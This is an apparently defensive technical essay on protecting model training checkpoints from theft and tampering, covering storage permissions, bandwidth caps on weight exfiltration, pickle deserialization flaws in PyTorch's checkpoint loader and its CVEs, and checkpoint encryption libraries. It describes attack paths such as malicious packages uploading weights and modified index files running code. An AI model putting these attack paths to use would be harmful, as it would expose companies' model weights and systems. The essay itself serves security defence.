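As written, Amazon's S3 connector can't save a checkpoint with write-only credentials. Before saving, PyTorch's file writer checks whether the checkpoint already has a `.metadata` file. S3 treats this check as a read, and if the caller can neither read nor list objects, it returns "forbidden" even when the file does not exist. The connector takes only "not found" to mean that the file doesn't exist, so the save would fail before uploading any weights. Renaming the index at the end also requires permission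 to read and delete the temporary copy.

The role needs permission to list object names and to read and delete the small index files, while the `.distcp` files can stay write-only. As long as no custom planner has put weights in the index, the role cannot read stored weights. NVIDIA's writer may need fewer permissions, because with MSC it writes `.metadata` directly and skips the check and the rename. A company would still have to test which requests MSC itself makes.

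Restoring a run requires read access to its checkpoint, and large jobs would need this access often because they can fail several times a day. A separate service could issue a credential that covers only the latest checkpoint and expires soon after the restart.

| Measure | Attack it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Write-only role | Downloading stored checkpoints with the trainer's credential | Overwriting them; copying current weights from memory |
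| Short-lived credential for one checkpoint | Using a stolen credential later, or on other checkpoints | Misuse before it expires; code in the trainer that gets each new one |
| Signed upload address, which a separate service issues for one object name and a limited time | Listing, reading or deleting anything with the trainer's storage access | Replacing that object until the address expires |
| Object lock, which blocks deletion and replacement for a set period | Destroying checkpoints, for sabotage or ransom | Reading them |
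| Separate account for older checkpoints | Theft or deletion by someone who controls the training account | Theft from the training account; any role that can enter both accounts |

Object locks increase storage use and make it harder to keep weights secret, because no one can delete the locked copies early. A run that saves 980 GB every 9.3 minutes, the interval that MLCommons models for 16,000 accelerators, would produce about 152 TB a day. Locking every save for a week would therefore keep more than a petabyte of copies. Locking a few selected checkpoints seems more sensible.

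Some libraries include safeguards against accidents. OLMo-core, for example, will not clear a remote directory close to the top of a bucket unless the caller sets `force=True`, but a malicious caller can set it too. Storage permissions are much stronger because the storage service enforces them outside the trainer.

Even so, none of the measures in the table restricts what code in the trainer does with plaintext it already has. A malicious package could create a second S3 client with the attacker's own credentials and upload the current weights to the attacker's bucket. A firewall that allows all traffic to S3 would not block this upload. Stricter network rules can limit the trainer to the company's own buckets. They are well worth having, but they depend on more software that a capable attacker could break.

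### A physical cap on outbound data

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes a defense that relies on model weights being much larger than most secrets. If hardware limits how much data can leave a group of servers, an attacker who controls all of them still can't get the weights out quickly. A later comment on the proposal adds that the limit could slow a theft enough to force attackers to break in physically.

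In the SL5 draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues apply this idea to Weight Enclaves, calling for hardware that limits the rate of all outbound traffic. The cap is meant to hold even if every other defense fails or nobody notices the theft. Companies would set the rate according to the size of their models and the attackers they expect. The draft gives no number and lists the thresholds as an open question.

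The table compares two illustrative rates, an ordinary data-center link at 10 gigabits per second and a cap of 1 megabit per second. Each transfer time is the size in bits divided by the rate. The working weights are 140 GB, or 1.12 trillion bits, and take 1.12 million seconds to transfer at 1 megabit per second.

| What leaves | Size | At 10 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint | 980 GB | 13 minutes | 91 days |
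| 16-bit working weights | 140 GB | 1.9 minutes | 13 days |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 35 GB | 28 seconds | 3.2 days |
| 256-bit encryption key | 32 bytes | Under a millisecond | Under a millisecond |

A cap of 1 megabit per second would be too high for this model, because the draft's attacker can work for years and even 13 days is too short a delay. Making theft of the 4-bit version take a year would require a cap of about 9 kilobits per second, which leaves very little room for useful output. The cap can be higher for larger models. With a trillion parameters at 4 bits each, about 127 kilobits per second would give the same one-year delay. The draft acknowledges that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. It suggests reducing those outputs, such as by removing a model's reasoning text before sending its answers. It also recommends monitoring,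 which could catch a slow theft before it finishes.

Routine checkpoints can't fit under any useful cap on outbound bandwidth. Sending out 980 GB every 9.3 minutes requires about 14 gigabits per second, and at that rate a thief could copy out the working weights in 80 seconds. Saving once a day would still require 91 megabits per second, enough to copy them out in under three and a half hours. The working weights are a seventh of the checkpoint, so on any schedule, a link just fast enough for the saves could carry them out in a seventh of the time between saves.

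Checkpoint storage therefore has to be inside the enclave. The draft recommends putting any system that needs high data volumes there, so that its traffic never crosses the boundary. The draft also rules out external connections for the whole SL5 network, so a company could not use Amazon's public S3 service. The company could run an S3-compatible store inside the enclave with the same storage clients, but it would still have the problems with shared credentials.

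Transfers too large for the cap must travel on encrypted physical media. The draft requires each enclave to be in one building and forbids direct network links between enclaves, so this also applies to copying a checkpoint to a second site. A 980 GB checkpoint fits on a single solid-state drive, so this is practical for an occasional backup or a finished model, but not for saving every few minutes. The draft acknowledges that training across several sites may be infeasible under this rule.

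Encrypting checkpoints would not make it safe to keep them outside the enclave, because a thief who copied the files would need only the 32-byte key from the enclave to decrypt them. The saves would also still exceed the hardware cap, which applies to encrypted bytes too.

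## How loading a checkpoint can run hostile code

Anyone who can change a checkpoint between saving and loading controls part of the trainer's input. In DCP's default format, some of the checkpoint's bytes can make Python call functions. An attacker with write access to checkpoint storage may therefore be able to run code inside the processes that are about to hold the weights.

Because loading a checkpoint can run hostile code, a write-only storage role gives weaker protection. A thief with such a role could replace files in the latest checkpoint with malicious ones and wait for the job to restart. On the 16,000-accelerator cluster that MLCommons describes, the wait would average about three hours. The hostile code would then run with the trainer's full access, including any read credential the job received for the restore.

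### The steps of one load

The training script builds the model and optimizer before loading, so every tensor already exists at its final size, normally in accelerator memory. The script passes DCP's `load` function a dictionary of these tensors, and DCP overwrites their contents. According to PyTorch's documentation and PyTorch's source code for version 2.7, the load goes as follows:

1. DCP calls `state_dict` on each Stateful object to get the target tensors. Any state-dict methods that researchers have written therefore run during loads as well as saves.
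2. Every rank reads the `.metadata` file and rebuilds the index from it.
3. The planner on each rank compares the index with the target tensors and lists the pieces to read. The coordinator can change these plans, but the default planner leaves them alone.
4. The storage reader opens each file and selects the byte range that the index gives for each piece. If the index lists transformations for a piece, such as encryption, the reader reverses them.
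5. For a tensor, `torch.load` rebuilds the stored piece in host memory. The reader cuts out the part that this rank needs, checks its size and copies it into the target tensor.
6. For anything else, such as configuration, the reader passes the bytes to the planner's `load_bytes` method, which typically rebuilds the object with `torch.load`.
7. DCP calls `load_state_dict` on each Stateful object with the loaded values.

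Step 5 creates another plaintext copy in host memory, which can include weights from outside the rank's own shard. For example, if a job saved a matrix in eight pieces and reloads it on 16 ranks, each rank rebuilds a piece twice as large as the part it keeps. A custom load planner can also read the plaintext, because DCP passes every tensor it loads to the planner's `commit_tensor` method.

A file can attack the trainer wherever the software turns stored bytes into Python objects, which happens in three places:

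| Stored data | Share of the checkpoint | How PyTorch reads it | Can it call functions of its own choosing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensors | Nearly all | `torch.load` with a restricted loader | Not by design |
| Non-tensor values | Tiny | `torch.load`; PyTorch's example planner turns the restriction off | Yes, if the restriction is off |
| `.metadata` index | Tiny | Python's standard pickle loader | Yes |

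Almost all of the bytes go through the restricted loader, but an attacker needs to change only one small file that does not.

### Why pickle can run code

A pickle file is a list of instructions for a simple machine inside Python. Most of the instructions create ordinary values such as numbers, strings and lists. Others rebuild more complicated objects, including tensors, by importing a function or class by name and calling it with arguments from the file. The standard loader does not limit which functions a file can name, so a file could call one that starts a program or opens a network connection. The call happens during loading, so checking the type of the finished object afterward does not prevent it.

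*BC-Breaking Change*, a post by mikaylagawarecki on PyTorch's developer forum, cites a ByteDance intern who attacked training on a large cluster, partly by putting code into model checkpoints. The damage such code can do depends on what the loading process is allowed to do. *CVE-2025-23298* (Girnus, 2025) describes a flaw in how an NVIDIA library for recommendation models loaded checkpoints, which could let an attacker run code as root, the account with full control of a server.

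Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) explains that a pickle file with no model in it can still corrupt a model that the same program loads. In a training job, that file could be a saved data-loader position or a cached configuration, which people are less likely to guard carefully. In its documentation for Ascend chips, Huawei warns operators to keep unauthorized users from writing to the checkpoint directory or any directory above it.

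Scanning files for known attacks is unreliable. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) lists ways to evade scanners that look for suspicious patterns, such as delaying the attack or first checking which machine the code is running on.

### The `weights_only` restriction

Setting `weights_only=True` in `torch.load` replaces the standard pickle loader with a restricted one. The restricted loader calls only the functions and classes on an allowlist and does not import anything that a file names. In Debian's *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, a copy of an early version of the loader, the allowlist contains tensor types, the functions that rebuild tensors, and ordered dictionaries. The loader also restricts individual pickle instructions. For instance, the instruction that appends an item works only on lists. PyTorch made `weights_only=True` the default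 in version 2.6.

Users can add to the allowlist, and may need to before a training checkpoint will load. NVIDIA shows Megatron users how to allow `argparse.Namespace`, a class that holds command-line settings, when a load fails without it. That class is probably harmless, but each addition expands what a file can create or call. A researcher who wants to get past an error message might not review the addition carefully.

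Two vulnerabilities have shown that the restricted loader is not a reliable security boundary:

| | CVE-2025-32434 | CVE-2026-24747 |
|---|---|---|
| Public since | April 2025 | January 2026 |
| Affected versions | Up to 2.5.1 | All before 2.10.0 |
| Effect with `weights_only=True` | A file could run commands | A file could corrupt memory and potentially run code |
| Published cause | None | Missing checks on instructions and data sizes |

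OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, notes that PyTorch's own security page had described `weights_only=True` as safe. Developers who turned this setting on before version 2.6 were following official advice but were still open to attack by anyone who knew about the flaw.

OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) explains that the second flaw had two causes. The loader let a file apply an instruction meant for dictionaries to other objects, and it didn't check that a tensor's declared size matched the data in the file. An attacker could corrupt memory without naming any forbidden function, so even a perfect allowlist would not have prevented this. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* (2026), the US government's record of the flaw, confirms that version 2.10.0 fixes it.

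DCP uses this restricted loader for every tensor, so flaws in the loader can matter for `.distcp` files as well as for ordinary PyTorch files. One researcher, Ji'an Zhou, found both flaws, so the adversary described in the SL5 draft could plausibly find more.

According to PyTorch's *torch.load* page, the restricted loader now always validates the positions stored in sparse tensors (tensors that list only their nonzero values), because bad positions could cause reads outside the tensor's memory. The page still tells users never to load data from an untrusted source.

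If an attacker can write to a company's storage, the company's own checkpoints are untrusted, and a training job still has to load them to recover from a failure. One reply in *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, says that CVE-2025-32434 matters only to people who load untrusted models, which they shouldn't do anyway. That makes sense for someone loading files from their own laptop, but a training job can't follow that advice when its own checkpoints are untrusted.

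The restriction is still well worth using, because with it an attacker who can change the file also needs a flaw in the loader to run code. Companies should also check the libraries they use on top of PyTorch. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31221* (2026) reports that in versions of PyTorch Lightning up to 2.6.0, this popular training library's checkpoint loader called `torch.load` without requesting the restriction. Since PyTorch 2.6, the restriction applies by default when a call leaves the option out, so the risk may also depend on which PyTorch version is installed.

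### The index is also a pickle file

`weights_only` does not protect DCP's index file, `.metadata`. In version 2.7, PyTorch's storage reader loads it with Python's plain `pickle.load`. All ranks read this file, so one modified index could run code in all 64 trainers of the 70-billion-parameter example before they load any weights.

Newer versions may have the same problem. *PyTorch DCP Metadata Pickle Deserialization RCE*, a 2026 user report, quotes the same call from version 2.12.0 and says a modified index still runs code. It also quotes code in which the default planner loads non-tensor values with the restriction off. This is a single unconfirmed account, but a company can check it quickly by reading the `read_metadata` and `load_bytes` methods in the version it uses.

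Megatron Core extends the same reader, according to NVIDIA's *core.dist_checkpointing.strategies.cached_metadata_filesystem_reader*, and AWS imports it for the S3 connector. Both libraries inherit the unsafe call unless they replace it. NVIDIA's assurance that Megatron loads only tensors and allowlisted classes may therefore not cover the index.

The default index doesn't need pickle, because everything in it could be stored as JSON, a plain-text data format. A company that has to keep the existing format could use a restricted loader that accepts only the few classes the index contains. Either approach would break custom planners that put arbitrary Python objects in the index, but a secure loader should refuse those objects.

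A pickled index would also undermine the code-signing rule for Weight Enclaves in the SL5 draft, because it is in effect an unsigned program that the enclave's trainers load at every restart.

### Flaws in loaders that promised safety

Replacing pickle with a data format does not guarantee safety either. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues compared the protections in five machine-learning frameworks and five model-sharing hubs. They then searched by hand for flaws in two loaders advertised as restoring whole models securely: the "safe mode" of Keras, a deep-learning library, and Skops, which loads models from the scikit-learn library.

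Both loaders describe models in JSON, which has no instructions for calling functions. The researchers nevertheless found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model file run arbitrary code:

| Loader | What went wrong | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | The file could name a function from outside Keras, and the loader would use it as a layer | 1 |
| Keras | After a fix for that flaw, the file could still use Keras's own functions to turn safe mode off | 1 |
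| Skops | The loader's safety check did not cover the values that decided which function it called | 2 |
| Keras and Skops | The loader accepted an older format and silently dropped its protections | 2 |

The JSON was dangerous only because the loaders used it to look up and call Python functions. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that, in any format, the more a file can express, the more ways there are to attack the loader. The developers fixed all six flaws, but Google's security team told the researchers that it would no longer treat Keras's safe mode as a security boundary.

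The researchers also uploaded their attacks, with permission, to Hugging Face, the only one of the five hubs with built-in scanners. The site labeled two of the Skops attacks "Safe" because none of its scanners supported that format. One scanner identified pickle files by their extension, so changing a malicious file's extension could keep the scanner from flagging it.

Safety labels also affected how people judged the risk. The researchers showed code samples to 53 people who had loaded or shared models. With safe mode off, 44 were concerned that the file could run code, compared with 8 when it was on. For PyTorch's `weights_only`, the number fell from 28 to 13. The survey was small, but it suggests that a setting's name can stop people from asking what it does.

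The study did not include attacks on `weights_only` or safetensors, and it looked at shared models instead of private training checkpoints. Its findings on older formats still apply to checkpoints. If a company adopts a safer format but its loader still accepts the old one, an attacker can supply a file in the old format. *PickleBall* (2025) notes that developers who convert models to safetensors often keep the pickle version beside it.

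Restricted loaders can also reject legitimate files. *PickleBall* describes a loader that works out which functions each type of model needs. The loader blocked every malicious file in the paper's dataset but loaded only 79.8% of the harmless ones, and attackers could still try to misuse the functions it allows. The problem is easier for a company loading its own checkpoints because it decides what goes into them.

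### What safetensors fixes

A safetensors file begins with a short JSON header that gives each tensor's name, number format, shape and position. The rest is the tensors' raw bytes. The format has no way to specify a function to call, so it avoids the danger built into pickle's design.

It leaves several other problems:

- The parser still reads a header that an attacker may have written. It has to check that every size and position makes sense, and a mistake could corrupt memory, as in CVE-2026-24747.
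- A valid file can contain altered weights, or genuine weights from an old checkpoint. Signed manifests, which a later section covers, address this.
- The weights are still in plaintext, with their names attached.

PyTorch's HuggingFaceStorageWriter and HuggingFaceStorageReader let DCP save and load safetensors files. PyTorch also has a reader for quantized models, which store their weights at reduced precision. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_automodel.checkpoint._backports.filesystem*, adapted from newer DCP code, imports names for a DCP version number and custom metadata in safetensors files. This suggests that the files record how DCP split each tensor, which would make a pickled index unnecessary. A company should confirm this for its own version.

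Developers can also choose safetensors as the format in DCP's ordinary file writer, but PyTorch's documentation for that writer still describes a separate `.metadata` file. A company could remove pickle from nearly all of a 980 GB checkpoint and still have it in `.metadata`, which every rank reads first.

Switching to safetensors can also disable encryption without warning. In version 2.7, the code for this format writes tensors directly to the file, bypassing the file writer's experimental encryption hook. If a developer relies on that hook, the weights could be stored as plaintext. The current file writer accepts both settings, so a company should test them together and check that the resulting files are encrypted.

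### Checking the bytes before parsing them

A safer loader authenticates the stored bytes, then parses them in a process without secrets, and gives the trainer only plain tensor data and simple settings.

The loader has to authenticate a checkpoint before parsing it, because a hostile file can take over the parser. Authenticated encryption, the subject of the next section, can detect any change to the stored data. The check must cover the index as well as the tensors. The loader should also keep the checked bytes in its own memory and parse that copy, since attacker-controlled storage could return different data on a second read.

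Even an authenticated checkpoint can be hostile, because authentication only shows that someone with the key wrote it. A malicious package in the trainer could insert code into a checkpoint during a save, and the trainer would then authenticate the checkpoint as usual. Even if the company later discovered the package, removed it and rebuilt every server, restoring that checkpoint could run the attacker's code again.

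For this reason, the parser should run in a separate process with no network access, credentials or keys. A small trusted program can fetch, authenticate and decrypt the bytes, then pass them to the parser. A process that parses only the index and non-tensor values normally holds no weights, so hostile code running in it could steal little. A process that parses tensors must hold some weights, so it should receive no more than one rank's data and be able to send it only back to the loader.

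A simple tensor format needs very little parsing. DCP loads into existing tensors, so the trainer already has the expected name, shape and number format of each one. For example, a 16-bit matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns must occupy exactly 134,217,728 bytes. The loader can reject data of any other length and copy data of the correct length without interpreting it.

The loader should check the index just as strictly. PyTorch 2.7's reader joins the index's file names to the checkpoint directory without checking that the result stays inside it, so a modified index could point to a different checkpoint. The reader also skips decryption unless the index specifies it. The trainer's own configuration should specify which files to read and whether to decrypt them.

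The parser also needs a safe way to return its results. Python's standard queues for sending objects between processes use pickle, so a compromised parser could attack the trainer through them. Returning the tensors through shared memory and the settings as JSON with a fixed layout would avoid this.

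## Encrypting checkpoints in software

The trainer can encrypt a checkpoint before passing it to the storage client. The storage service and anyone with a stolen storage credential then get only ciphertext (encrypted data), and the loader can reject files that someone has changed. Both protections depend on keeping the key from attackers, which is hard when research code runs in the process that uses the key.

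### Authenticated encryption and nonces

Authenticated encryption hides data and detects any change to it. The most common form, AES-GCM, takes a secret key, a nonce, the plaintext and optional "associated data", which it authenticates without encrypting. It produces ciphertext as long as the plaintext, plus a 16-byte tag. Decryption needs the same key, nonce and associated data. If any of these differs, or if one bit of the ciphertext has changed, the tag check fails and the software should return no plaintext.

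A nonce is a value that must never repeat under the same key. It doesn't have to be secret, so software usually stores it beside the ciphertext. AES-GCM turns the key $K$ and nonce $N$ into a stream of random-looking bits, $S(K,N)$, and combines it with the plaintext $P$ using XOR, an operation that flips a bit of $P$ wherever the stream has a 1. If two plaintexts share a key and a nonce, the stream cancels out:

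$$C_1 \oplus C_2 = \big(P_1 \oplus S(K,N)\big) \oplus \big(P_2 \oplus S(K,N)\big) = P_1 \oplus P_2$$

If AES-GCM encrypts two pieces of data with the same key and nonce, a thief who knows one plaintext can compute the other without the key. For example, a company fine-tuning a public model may save a checkpoint before the first step, which contains the public weights. If a later checkpoint reuses the same key and nonces, the thief can recover the matching parts of the fine-tuned model. Reusing a nonce also helps an attacker forge authentication tags.

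Training jobs can easily repeat nonces by accident:

- If every rank counts up from zero under a shared key, 64 ranks will each use nonce 0.
- If the nonce comes from the step number, a run that rolls back after a loss spike will reuse it when it saves the same step again with different weights.
- If a writer process forks, the copy can inherit the state of the random number generator, and both processes may then produce the same "random" nonces.

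Taking random nonces from the operating system avoids all three problems, as long as each key is used for a limited number of encryptions. AES-GCM nonces are normally 96 bits long, and NIST, the US standards agency, allows at most $2^{32}$ encryptions per key when the nonces are random. At that limit, the chance that any two nonces match is about one in 8.6 billion.

The 980 GB checkpoint of the 70-billion-parameter model, divided into 2 MiB chunks, needs about 467,000 encryptions:

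$$\frac{980 \times 10^9}{2{,}097{,}152} \approx 467{,}300 \qquad\qquad \frac{2^{32}}{467{,}300} \approx 9{,}190$$

One key is therefore enough for about 9,190 checkpoints. A job that saves every 9.3 minutes would reach that limit in 59 days. Each chunk also needs a 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag, which add about 13 MB to each checkpoint.

### Envelope encryption

Using a new key for every checkpoint keeps a job far below the nonce limit. Envelope encryption makes these keys manageable. The software generates a random data key, encrypts the checkpoint with it, then encrypts ("wraps") the data key with a second key held elsewhere, such as in a key-management service. It stores only the wrapped copy of the data key.

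To replace the wrapping key, a company re-encrypts 32 bytes per checkpoint instead of 980 GB. It can also make a checkpoint unreadable by destroying every copy of its data key. This works even on forgotten backups and on locked objects that nobody can delete yet. However, the company must store the wrapped key where it can delete it. If the only copy is inside the locked checkpoint, the company would have to destroy the wrapping key, which would also make every other checkpoint that depends on that key unreadable.

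### Chunks that a loader can read separately

An authentication tag covers a whole message, so a loader has to process the entire message before it can safely use any of it. If each rank's file were one message, a rank would have to decrypt about 15 GB to load a few rows of a matrix. AES-GCM also limits each message to about 64 GiB.

A chunked format encrypts each fixed-size piece separately. To read bytes $a$ up to but not including $b$ with chunk size $c$, the loader fetches chunks $\lfloor a/c \rfloor$ through $\lfloor (b-1)/c \rfloor$. A 16-bit matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns fills 64 chunks of 2 MiB, with 128 rows in each. A rank that needs half the rows decrypts 32 chunks, but one that needs half the columns must decrypt all 64, because every chunk holds part of every column.

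Smaller chunks allow more precise reads but add overhead. With 4 KiB chunks, the same checkpoint would need 239 million encryptions and 6.7 GB of nonces and tags, and one key would reach the limit after 17 checkpoints.

Chunking also creates a risk that an attacker could rearrange the chunks undetected. Each chunk passes its own tag check in any position unless the format includes the chunk's correct position in the associated data.

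| Change to the stored files | Associated data that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Swapping two chunks of a tensor | Chunk number |
| Swapping chunks between tensors | Tensor name and slice |
| Cutting off the end of a tensor | Total number of chunks |
| Inserting a chunk from another checkpoint under the same key | Checkpoint identifier |

The loader must already know the correct values. If it reads them from an unauthenticated index, an attacker who rearranges the chunks can change the index to match.

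### The encryption hook in DCP

PyTorch's file writer accepts a StreamTransformExtension, a class that transforms data on its way to and from a file. The documentation in PyTorch's *torch / distributed / checkpoint / _extension.py* lists compression and encryption as uses and marks the whole module as experimental. The only extension included in the module is for compression. The hook was probably added in version 2.7, since Debian's 2.6 copy of *filesystem.py* doesn't import the module.

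During a save, the writer calls the extension's `transform_to` method once for each tensor or other item. The method takes the output stream and returns a new stream that encrypts whatever is written to it. `torch.save` writes the tensor to the new stream, and the writer then closes it, at which point the extension can add a final tag. The writer also records a short descriptor in the `.metadata` index, such as `stream.zstd/1` for the compression extension. During a load, DCP uses the name in the descriptor to find the extension's class, creates an instance from the version number, and calls its `transform_from` method.

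This works well for compression, but encryption needs information that the interface doesn't supply:

- **The key.** DCP gives a newly created extension only the version text. The extension has to find its key somewhere else, such as in a global variable or through a key service, and other code in the trainer can usually look there too.
- **The tensor's identity.** `transform_to` receives a stream without the tensor's name or position, so the extension can't put them in the associated data. An attacker who edits `.metadata` could swap two tensors of the same shape, and both would still decrypt.
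- **The part to read.** Because DCP loads each stored piece in full, a chunked format saves no work. If the extension's stream doesn't support seeking, the reader first decrypts the whole piece into a buffer, which adds another plaintext copy.

A company that wants these features would have to write its own storage writer and reader, or change PyTorch's.

When a job uses both compression and encryption, encryption has to come first in the list of extensions. The writer wraps the stream in list order, so the data passes through the last extension first. If encryption were last, the compressor would receive ciphertext, which it can't shrink.

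The PyTorch team and IBM tested the compression extension on models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, using eight GPUs. Compression shrank checkpoints by about 22%. With one writing thread per rank, it increased the time to save the larger model from 5.37 to 8.45 seconds. With eight threads, the time rose from 3.37 to 3.65 seconds, or 8%. Encryption would probably add less time than compression, because a modern processor core can encrypt several gigabytes per second, and compression in the one-thread test added about 3 seconds for 2 GB of data per rank.

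### What the hook leaves in plaintext

In PyTorch 2.7, saving tensors as safetensors bypasses the extension. For each tensor, PyTorch's writer creates an encrypting stream but closes it without writing to it. The writer then assembles all the tensors into safetensors format and writes them straight to the underlying file. Non-tensor values still go through the extension, so a job could encrypt its configuration but store its weights in plaintext.

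The index would also be misleading, because the writer records the extension's descriptor for every tensor regardless of format. Anyone who audited the checkpoint by reading `.metadata` would conclude that the weights were encrypted. Someone might notice the mistake at the first restore, but by then the plaintext would already be in storage. If the extension adds a nonce or tag to each stream, those bytes would come before the safetensors header, and the file would fail to load.

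The writer also saves `.metadata` without calling any extension, so the index stays readable, along with anything a custom planner has added.

NVIDIA's 2025 copy of a later PyTorch version has the same gaps. It still writes both safetensors data and `.metadata` without passing them through the extension. PyTorch's documentation, last updated in July 2026, doesn't warn against combining an extension with safetensors, so the behavior of the current release is uncertain. A developer can easily test it by saving a tensor filled with one recognizable value and searching the resulting files for its bytes. The test is worth repeating for every format in use and after every PyTorch upgrade.

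### tensorizer, CryptoTensors and MindSpore

Some projects offer ready-made encryption for model files. The tensorizer library, from the cloud company CoreWeave, is designed for saving and loading models quickly. CryptoTensors is a research prototype that extends safetensors. MindSpore, Huawei's machine-learning framework, can encrypt checkpoints as it saves them.

| | tensorizer | CryptoTensors | MindSpore |
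|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | XSalsa20-Poly1305 | AES-256-GCM in published tests | AES-GCM |
| Unit of encryption | Chunk of up to 2 MiB | Whole tensor | Parameter file; no smaller unit documented |
| Key handling | One random key, or a key made from a passphrase | A data key per tensor, wrapped with a master key | The script passes a key to the save function |
| Tensor names and shapes | Plaintext, with no authentication | Plaintext, with a signature | Not documented |
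| Published cost | 31 GiB/s on about 26 cores | About 60% more time to save | None |

#### tensorizer

XSalsa20-Poly1305 uses 192-bit nonces, so random ones are extremely unlikely to repeat, however many checkpoints a company saves. tensorizer's *Tensor Encryption* explains that the library stores authentication tags separately from the data. The ciphertext is therefore the same size as the plaintext, and the library can encrypt in place.

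When a script turns on decryption, tensorizer rejects unencrypted tensor data. This is safer than DCP's reader, which decrypts only what the index specifies. But CoreWeave warns that the encryption doesn't protect against reordering or truncation of chunks, and doesn't authenticate tensor names or shapes. An attacker with write access but no key could therefore damage a model by shuffling its chunks.

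Tensorizer's passphrase option runs the passphrase through Argon2id, a deliberately slow function that takes about half a second and 256 MiB of memory at the default setting. This slows down a thief who has the file and is guessing passphrases. It doesn't protect against code in the trainer that can read the passphrase, which tensorizer's own example takes from an environment variable.

#### CryptoTensors

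*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li et al., 2025) encrypts every tensor with its own random data key and wraps these keys with a master key. The file's header holds the wrapped keys, nonces and tags, and a digital signature covers the header. Since the signature ties each tag to a tensor name and position, an attacker can't swap tensors within a file without invalidating the signature. A later release also supports AES-128-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305.

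Each tensor has a single tag, so a loader has to decrypt a whole tensor to verify any slice of it. The format also keeps the data layout of safetensors, so an ordinary safetensors loader will open the file and return ciphertext as if it were weights, without an error.

Two parts of the design would be risky for restoring training checkpoints. The loader treats any file without encryption fields as an ordinary safetensors file, so an attacker could replace an encrypted checkpoint with an unencrypted one. The loader also finds the signing key through a reference inside the file. Unless something else limits which keys it accepts, an attacker could sign a forged file and point the loader to a matching key. A company should require encryption and list the accepted signing keys in the trainer's own configuration.

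Zhu and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on one server. Encryption increased saving time in PyTorch by an average of 62%. For the largest model, the time to save to a file rose from 77 to 150 seconds. The cipher accounted for a small part of the increase. For one tensor of about 300 MiB, encryption added 0.21 seconds, of which 0.17 went to copying the tensor and 0.046 to encrypting it. Peak memory when saving to a file rose by about half, because the library kept the copy until it had finished writing.

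Loading the largest model in PyTorch took 95 seconds with encryption and 1.6 without. The unencrypted load can't have come from disk, because a single hard drive can't read more than 60 GB at about 40 GB per second. The file was probably already in the operating system's cache. NumPy gives a fairer comparison, at 95 seconds with encryption and 41 without. Decryption was again a small part of the total, at about 0.055 seconds for the 300 MiB tensor. Peak memory for that tensor reached nearly 900 MiB, because the encrypted buffer and two plaintext copies (the decrypted buffer and the final Python object) all existed at once.

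The paper also suggests encrypting only some of the tensors. Encrypting a random 10% of them added about 5% to the saving time. The paper cites research showing that a small share of weights has most of the effect on a model's behavior, but it didn't test whether a thief could repair a model with those weights missing. The idea is even less attractive for a training checkpoint, which holds both 16-bit and 32-bit copies of the weights, because a developer could easily encrypt one copy and miss the other. Since the cipher accounts for so little of the overhead, a company may as well encrypt everything.

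#### MindSpore

In MindSpore's *Model Encryption Protection*, the script passes a key to the checkpoint settings, and MindSpore encrypts each checkpoint during training. The example key is a 16-character string in the source code. Developers should replace it, but the interface encourages them to keep the key in a Python variable.

The guide advises erasing the key from memory after use and gives code that overwrites the variable's bytes. For periodic saves, however, the key must stay in memory until the last save. The settings object holds it in an attribute named `_enc_key`, which any other code in the process can read in one line.

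MindSpore's newer distributed writer may not encrypt checkpoints. MindSpore's *Coverage for hyper_parallel / core / checkpoint / filesystem_storage.py* shows the writer saving each rank's tensors to a safetensors file by passing only the tensors and a path. Unless something else supplies a key, those files will contain plaintext.

### How long encryption takes

Each of the 64 ranks in the running example saves about 15.3 GB. LMCache (2026), which makes software for reusing intermediate results when serving language models, estimates that one core can encrypt 4–8 GB per second with AES-128-GCM. The table also uses the time Zhu and colleagues report for encrypting one tensor, and tensorizer's speed divided by its 26 cores.

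| Basis of the estimate | Cipher | Speed | Time for a 15.3 GB shard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCache | AES-128-GCM | 4–8 GB/s per core | 1.9–3.8 seconds |
| Zhu and colleagues | AES-256-GCM | 6.8 GB/s, probably on one core | 2.3 seconds |
| tensorizer | XSalsa20-Poly1305 | 1.3 GB/s per core | 12 seconds |

All the ranks encrypt at the same time, so these estimates also apply to the whole checkpoint if every rank has one free core. They leave out extra copying, which the CryptoTensors tests suggest could take longer than the encryption. Eight ranks on a server also share its memory bandwidth, which is a likely limit on tensorizer's speed, according to its documentation.

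The time encryption takes is a weak reason to leave checkpoints in plaintext, because in an asynchronous save, encryption happens after staging and doesn't have to lengthen the pause in training. Each save in the Llama 3 405B test by Google and PyTorch took about 135 seconds, so a few more seconds in the background would hardly matter. Even in the fastest save described earlier, which took 17.74 seconds for a simulated 1.25-trillion-parameter model, most of the encryption could overlap with the transfer.

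A writer could also reduce exposure in host memory by encrypting the staged copy in place as soon as staging finishes. That copy would then be plaintext for a few seconds instead of the whole save, and pinned buffers that stay in memory between saves would hold ciphertext. DCP's extension instead encrypts a stream and leaves the staged tensors unchanged.

### The key in the trainer's memory

AES-GCM and XSalsa20-Poly1305 are symmetric, meaning that the same key encrypts and decrypts. A trainer that encrypts its own checkpoints must hold that key, so the research code and packages in the same process can read it. This is the central weakness of encrypting in the trainer, because that is the code a company most wants to keep from decrypting stored weights.

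Envelope encryption doesn't protect old checkpoints if the trainer also holds the wrapping key, because malicious code can take that key and unwrap every old data key. It helps more if a key service generates each data key, gives the trainer both the plain and wrapped versions, and refuses to unwrap old keys. Malicious code that runs only briefly would then get the key to one checkpoint, though code that stays in the trainer can still collect each new key as it arrives.

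Erasing keys promptly is worthwhile but unreliable in Python. Libraries often copy a key into their own memory, and overwriting the original leaves those copies in place. A malicious package could also replace the encryption function with one that saves the key before encrypting.

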